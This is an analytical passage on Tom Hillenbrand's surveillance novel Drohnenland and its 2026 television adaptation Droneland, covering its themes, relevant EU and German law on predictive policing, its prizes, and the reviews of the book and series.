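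The state also depends on what people buy. Private companies such as John Tallan's multinational make and sell the Specs that almost everybody wears. Henderson describes surveillance in the novel as both an instrument of control and "intimately connected to consumer society", and her chapter discusses what people give up for convenience and security. People do benefit from the technology they buy. The drone that Pazzi's implant called might have saved him if his wound had been less severe. Nobody had to force him to have the implant, and the government did not have to pay for it.

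Rich people can more easily buy back some privacy. Pazzi lived in a penthouse without indoor cameras, while Yekta works in the building's monitored lobby and wears cheap North Korean Specs. Andrejevic distinguishes newer forms of monitoring from "panoptic" surveillance, which works by making people aware that someone may be watching. The term comes from Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates could never tell whether the guard was looking. Westerhuizen uses both kinds of surveillance on Yekta, first with his secret recording and then with the red light.

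Yekta also fits Henderson's contrast between data that can travel almost anywhere and people who cannot. Westerhuizen's Specs show Yekta's age, address and limited residence permit before Yekta has finished reading the policeman's badge, but the permit presumably restricts where he may live. In Calabria, soldiers with assault rifles guard the refugees in the camp while pictures of the refugees appear on a bar table in Brussels. The officials also lose some of their mobility, as Vogel's attachment to his chair shows.

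Henderson hopes for personal agency through the creative use of technology. Westerhuizen fits that hope, but the smugglers with their drones and whoever falsified the evidence also use technology creatively, and Henderson might like them less. She compares the novel with Marc Elsberg's thriller *Zero*. In her summary, a business in *Zero* gives people personal advice on health, careers and love, and rates everyone by the value of their data. Unscrupulous executives can then push users into reckless behaviour. The violence she describes in *Drohnenland* comes from the state rather than from the novel's companies.

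Hillenbrand's own opinions are harder to establish than hers. His 2016 re:publica speaker profile calls the book "a sci-fi thriller about mass surveillance". Since he also wrote about seventeenth-century spying in *Der Kaffeedieb*, he evidently doesn't regard surveillance as a product of computers. In *Hologrammatica*, set in 2088, society has turned against constant surveillance and passed new privacy laws, according to Henderson. (She places the events of *Drohnenland* in 2049, four years later than KiWi does.) The backlash suggests that he considers the surveillance state reversible, although a plot is weak evidence of what its author believes.

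*Drohnenland* appeared eleven months after June 2013, when newspapers began to publish documents on mass surveillance that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the American National Security Agency, had given them. The profile does not mention Snowden, and the date does not show whether he influenced the book, since Hillenbrand may have planned much of it before the first article appeared. The novel does resemble what Snowden described. Danchev (2016) recounts an exchange in which Snowden tells the film-maker Laura Poitras that intelligence staff watched drone videos at their desks in real time. Danchev calls the thrill of such pictures "at once virtual and visceral", which would also describe Westerhuizen watching Pazzi die again and again in slow motion.

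### European law in 2026

The real European Union restricts the kind of prediction that leads to children's deaths in the novel. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime solely by profiling that person or assessing their personality. The ban does not apply to software that supports a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. According to the Act's preamble, the ban also does not cover risk tools that do not profile people, such as customs software that uses known trafficking routes to predict where drugs may be hidden. The Act as a whole does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

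This rule would prohibit a simulation that condemned a child on the basis of personality and family background, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids executions whatever the evidence. Marquez's couriers are a harder case. The ban applies if Terry picks them out by their habits and character alone, but detectives who already have facts connecting a traveller to a shipment may use Terry to help assess those facts. Article 5's ban on crime prediction does not cover the forecast of Heuberger's train journey, which does not predict a crime.

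In Germany, the debate over predictive policing began before the software existed. *On Reaching a Crime Scene Ahead of the Criminal* examines the ideas of Horst Herold, who ran the Federal Criminal Police Office in the 1970s and wanted to apply cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, to policing. The article concludes that his concept ultimately served "to supplant the rule of law", and places it in the wider development of a "preventive state".

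On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on police laws in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed the automated analysis of stored data. Hesse was already using such a system, hessenDATA. The court held that connecting existing data can reveal new things about people and therefore intrudes on their rights again, even if the police collected each item lawfully. Police may still use the technique, but the more kinds of data and the more powerful the methods a law permits, the more concrete the danger must be. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse's continue with restrictions until the end of September 2023. Hesse rewrote its law that summer and kept the system, and Bavaria passed its own law for similar software in 2024.

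The ruling concerns crime prevention, whereas Westerhuizen is investigating a murder already committed, so its thresholds would not transfer directly to his case. Its reasoning about new knowledge, however, fits Terry's inference about Pazzi's sexuality. In the novel, an officer can obtain that inference by telling the computer to select what to log.

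## Prizes, critics and the 2026 television series

In 2015 *Drohnenland* won the Friedrich Glauser Prize for best crime novel and the Kurd Laßwitz Prize for best German-language science fiction novel. People who work in each genre chose the winner.

### Two prizes and a nomination

The Glauser Prize is named after the Swiss author of the Sergeant Studer mysteries. The Syndikat, an association of crime writers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, presents it at the Criminale, its annual festival. The association has about 750 active members, according to a BRF report on another year's ceremony. In choosing "Drohnenland", Hillenbrand's fellow crime writers honoured a novel whose detective looks for clues in a simulation.

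The Kurd Laßwitz Preis (2026) for best novel is decided by a vote among authors, translators, editors, publishers, graphic artists and specialist journalists who work professionally in the same three countries. They award points to books from the previous year, and the winner receives no money. In 2026 the organisers sent ballots to 290 people, of whom 116 took part and 91 voted on the best novel. This was the second-highest turnout ever, so unless the record was set in 2015, when *Drohnenland* won, no more than 116 people voted that year. The vote produces a ranking without reasons, so one can only guess what the voters liked about the novel. Voters are still interested in Hillenbrand. His *Thanatopia* came second in 2026 with 129 points, behind Nils Westerboer's *Lyneham* with 204.

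*Drohnenland* was also on a shortlist of six for the Deutscher Science Fiction Preis, alongside books by Andreas Brandhorst, Dietmar Dath and Westerboer, according to the American fan news site File 770 (2015). The jury chose Markus Orths's *Alpha & Omega*, subtitled "Apocalypse for Beginners", the site reported. The Science Fiction Club Deutschland, founded in 1955, awards the prize, which is worth 1,000 euros in each category, according to the prize's English page, *The German Science Fiction Award*.

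The Laßwitz win is the more surprising of the two, because KiWi had sold the book as a crime novel. The German writer and blogger Cora Buhlert (2015) welcomed the result and complained that the country's cultural critics did not seem to realise the novel was science fiction at all. Even Amazon's German site listed it under crime. The science fiction professionals had looked past the label. (The Nordic bookseller Adlibris now files the English edition under science fiction, so the book has changed shelves on its travels.)

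Crime writers and science fiction writers both rewarded the book, and its plot suggests that the elements each group might have enjoyed, the tired detective and the drones, are closely connected. Westerhuizen's central problem is that somebody has altered the evidence, and it exists only because the police have replaced visits and interviews with recordings. A reader who skipped the technology could not follow the murder inquiry.

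### Reviews and translations

The description of the English edition quotes praise for the novel from three publications. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, a leading German daily, calls it "a sweeping thriller about our future in the surveillance state" and considers such a book overdue, since Orwell has aged a little. Technology Review finds the plausibility of this future the scariest thing about it. The French magazine Les Inrockuptibles praises the pace and the "futuristic high-tech ideas".

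Hillenbrand published this edition himself, so he or somebody working for him chose the quotations. An ellipsis marks a cut in the middle of the Frankfurt one. The quotations show that each reviewer found something to admire. None of them is about the characters, the portrayal of women or the solution to the murder, any of which a reviewer with reservations might well have criticized.

Freitag (2026) is cooler about the novel in *Ermitteln im Überwachungsstaat*, a review of the series for the Catholic news agency KNA, calling it a relatively classic crime story set in the age of digital surveillance. He says this mainly to show how much bigger the series is, but it also points to a limitation of the novel. Westerhuizen's hard-boiled manner, including the way he looks at Bittman, was already old-fashioned in 2014, even though the book won a prize for the best science fiction novel.

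Science fiction specialists had noticed the book before it won prizes. Author Wars, an online bibliography, lists a review by Elisabeth Bösl in the yearbook *Das Science Fiction Jahr 2014*. This is consistent with Buhlert's complaint, which was about general cultural critics.

KiWi sold the French rights to Piranha and the Japanese rights to Kawade Shobo, but it does not control the English rights. Laura Caton won the Gutekunst Prize for Emerging Translators in 2016 for her English translation of a sample, and then translated the whole novel. Hillenbrand published her translation as *Drone State* in September 2018. Apple Books now sells it as *Droneland* and advertises the "MAJOR TV SERIES" above the description.

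Digitalcourage, a digital-rights group that campaigns for privacy, also sells the German edition in its online shop for 9.99 euros. The group evidently thinks the novel helps its cause, or at least that its supporters would enjoy it.

### From Brussels to Dresden

"Droneland", a series of six 45-minute episodes, started on 8 October 2026 on MagentaTV, Deutsche Telekom's streaming service. ZDF, a German public broadcaster, plans to show it in 2027. Nicolas Steil created the series and wrote it with Pierre Majerus, Jan Cronauer and Christophe Wagner, and Max Zähle and Félix Koch directed it, according to the television festival Series Mania. Companies from Luxembourg, Germany, the Netherlands and Poland co-produced it. Topkapi Films' *International Crime Thriller Series Droneland Has Started Shooting* (2025), an announcement from the Dutch partner, promises a "gritty and grounded" story with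 parallels to current debates about technology, populism and democracy.

The hero, now called Aart Westerfeld, deals in scrap and lives in an old bank vault in Dresden, which a war has largely destroyed. He grows tomatoes, potatoes and courgettes there. He is hunting the Sons of Night, an anarchist network that he blames for the death of his wife Ellen, an AI researcher, seven years earlier. After a failed act of revenge, Europol uses its drones to identify him and offers him a choice between prison and helping to solve the murder of a politician. His partner is Nina Bittman, one of Europol's best agents, and they come across a tech billionaire called Tallan.

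| | Novel | Series |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2045, according to KiWi | 2040, according to Freitag |
| Main setting | Brussels in the rain | Dresden in ruins |
| Detective | A serving chief inspector | A scrap dealer working for Europol under threat of prison |
| His wife | Dead, and from Wales | Killed seven years ago, which gives him his motive |
| Head of Europol | Jerôme Vogel, who hardly leaves his chair | Katarina Kush, who is paralysed and wears an exoskeleton |
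| Approaching vote | A new European constitution | The election of a European president |
| Tallan's product | Specs, which practically everyone wears | Eidolon, a virtual world "without limits" |
| What ordinary people own | Specs and other connected devices | Old phones |

Freitag counts the family story and the Europol chief among the additions. Both have some basis in the novel, where Westerhuizen is a widower and a veteran of the Solar War, and Vogel runs Europol. The revenge quest is new, and it changes the hero's position. In the novel, Westerhuizen belongs to the surveillance state, and the reader likes him but has to put up with how he treats Yekta. In the series, Westerfeld is one of the people Europol has caught, so viewers can more comfortably take his side against the system from the start. The awkward role passes to Bittman, who, according to Series Mania's summary, must question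 her loyalty to "the only system she believes in".

Freitag also writes that the makers have inflated the book into a European conspiracy thriller that goes far beyond the original. This is a little unfair to the novel, whose plot already includes three dead MEPs, a suspicious multinational and a conspiracy that threatens the whole continent.

A bigger change is that people have only old phones, not smartphones. In Knauth (2026), *KI, Überwachung und die Frage nach Macht*, a report by the German news agency dpa, Zähle says the makers chose to show "a less technologised dystopian parallel world", where much has stopped working since the war and the population has little digital technology. This makes sense as an account of life after a war. It also allows for a shabby look that Freitag enjoys, with bulky tube televisions in 2040.

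But it removes the people who, like Pazzi with his implant, help build the surveillance system through what they buy. The series' citizens own hardly anything that could record them, so the state has to watch them from above with drones. Tallan still offers something tempting in Eidolon, but he conceals that it can kill. Specs are a harder case because they do what the buyer wants and still help the police.

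The change also makes Europol's reconstructions harder to explain. The science fiction scholar Lars Schmeink (2026) compares the book and the series in the online magazine of the publisher Fischer Tor. He writes that investigators can use Mirrorspace, the series' version of the mirror space, to solve crimes committed in private rooms. If nobody in the room owned a recording device, the computer would presumably have to invent more of what happened there.

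Schmeink points to a scene in which a technician explains that Europol considers a reliability score below 75 per cent too low for reconstructing a crime. He concludes that up to a quarter of an accepted reconstruction could be hallucination, which he finds far too much to justify a murder arrest, let alone ordering a drone to kill. He adds that the series touches on the problem only briefly.

The score could mean at least two things. If 75 per cent is the share of a scene that recordings support, the missing quarter could be the wallpaper or the murderer's face, and the score would not show which. If it is the probability that the reconstruction identifies the right culprit, one arrest in four would be a mistake among cases that only just pass, and fewer among the rest. Although the score is ambiguous, it gives more warning than Westerhuizen gets in the mirrored field.

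Like the novel, the series is interested in punishing people for what they are predicted to do. Schmeink writes that its state can calculate who will become an offender, and he asks whether it may kill someone because an AI predicts that he will become a terrorist. Viewers may find such a killing easier to defend than the executions of children that Henderson reports from the novel, although neither the children nor the predicted terrorist has done anything yet.

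### How reviewers received the series

Freitag's review is mixed. He admires the obsessive detail of the sets and costumes, thinks the series looks great for most of its length, and finds Mirrorspace "astonishingly believable". He dislikes the mood, which he blames on a very German urge towards "institutionalised gloom". Luxembourg is a bright, futuristic utopia, while Dresden is almost always dark, even by day. (Film funds from both places supported the production.) Westerfeld is bad-tempered throughout, and Freitag remarks that even committed optimists would be in such surroundings.

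The same complaint doesn't quite apply to the novel's opening chapters, where jokes about Brussels lighten the tone. A scrap dealer in a ruined city offers fewer chances for such jokes.

The series gives women more senior jobs than they hold in the book's opening chapters, but Freitag finds the heroines "a little too beautiful" and the men a little too rugged, and he is unimpressed by couples with a fifteen-year age gap. The novel's detective is fourteen years older than his analyst, though KiWi's summary does not mention a romance.

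Eric Leimann (2026), in the television magazine Prisma, also notices how joyless this Europe feels, even though surveillance has, at least in theory, largely eradicated crime. He introduces Ellen as "naturally a brilliant AI researcher", which suggests that he finds her a familiar type. He and Freitag mention *Blade Runner* (1982), while Knauth is reminded of *The Matrix* (1999) and Schmeink of *Minority Report* (2002). The critics use these comparisons mostly to describe the series, but the comparisons also show how familiar much of its future already looks.

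### The claim that the novel foresaw the present

Leimann opens his review by reporting that Hillenbrand's novel "is considered visionary", and writes that it foresaw the present, with its omnipresent drones, big data and possible AI terror. Schmeink argues a similar point more fully. He calls the novel far more prophetic and radical than the series because it appeared in 2014, but credits the series with addressing urgent problems more pointedly. His article appears beside a link for buying the novel, on the site of a publisher in the same group as KiWi, but readers can easily assess his examples on their merits.

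The Dutch police increasingly use drones to catch speeding drivers, illegal parkers and even graffiti sprayers, and the police in Vienna used them to watch over the Eurovision Song Contest. Schmeink points out that people mostly discuss drones as weapons, as in Ukraine, or as a threat to airports, and tend to forget that a state can also use them on its own citizens. *Drohnenland* deals with both sides, since its smugglers have drones as well as its police. These police uses are still far from omnipresent surveillance, but the novel's drones are not omnipresent either, at least in the Flemish countryside.

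"Big data" is weaker evidence of foresight. When KiWi published the novel in May 2014, the phrase was already common, newspapers had been reporting on the Snowden documents for almost a year, and some American police forces were using predictive software. Google opened sales of its Glass data glasses to the American public that same month. A former journalist with an interest in technology could have found most of his material in the news. "Possible AI terror" is too vague to check.

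More interestingly, Schmeink observes that nearly all the components of the novel's surveillance network now exist, but nobody has yet combined them so thoroughly. Hillenbrand's originality lay largely in combining them, in Terry and the mirror space, and if Schmeink is right, this part has not come true. The novel was right about where several existing technologies were heading, and its larger forecast remains open until at least 2045. The reviewer in Technology Review praised much the same thing, a future that seemed plausible.

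The novel's most prescient detail may be that ordinary people wear Specs, an idea the makers of "Droneland" had dropped by the time they began filming in 2025. Siepmann (2026), in *Who's your Big Brother?*, a column for the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, describes how large companies market surveillance equipment for private use by giving buyers a feeling of control over others. She argues that such products, which people buy for their own safety or entertainment, damage everyone's safety and freedom. Her column includes a picture of the camera in Meta's smart glasses, and Hillenbrand's Specs raise the same problem.
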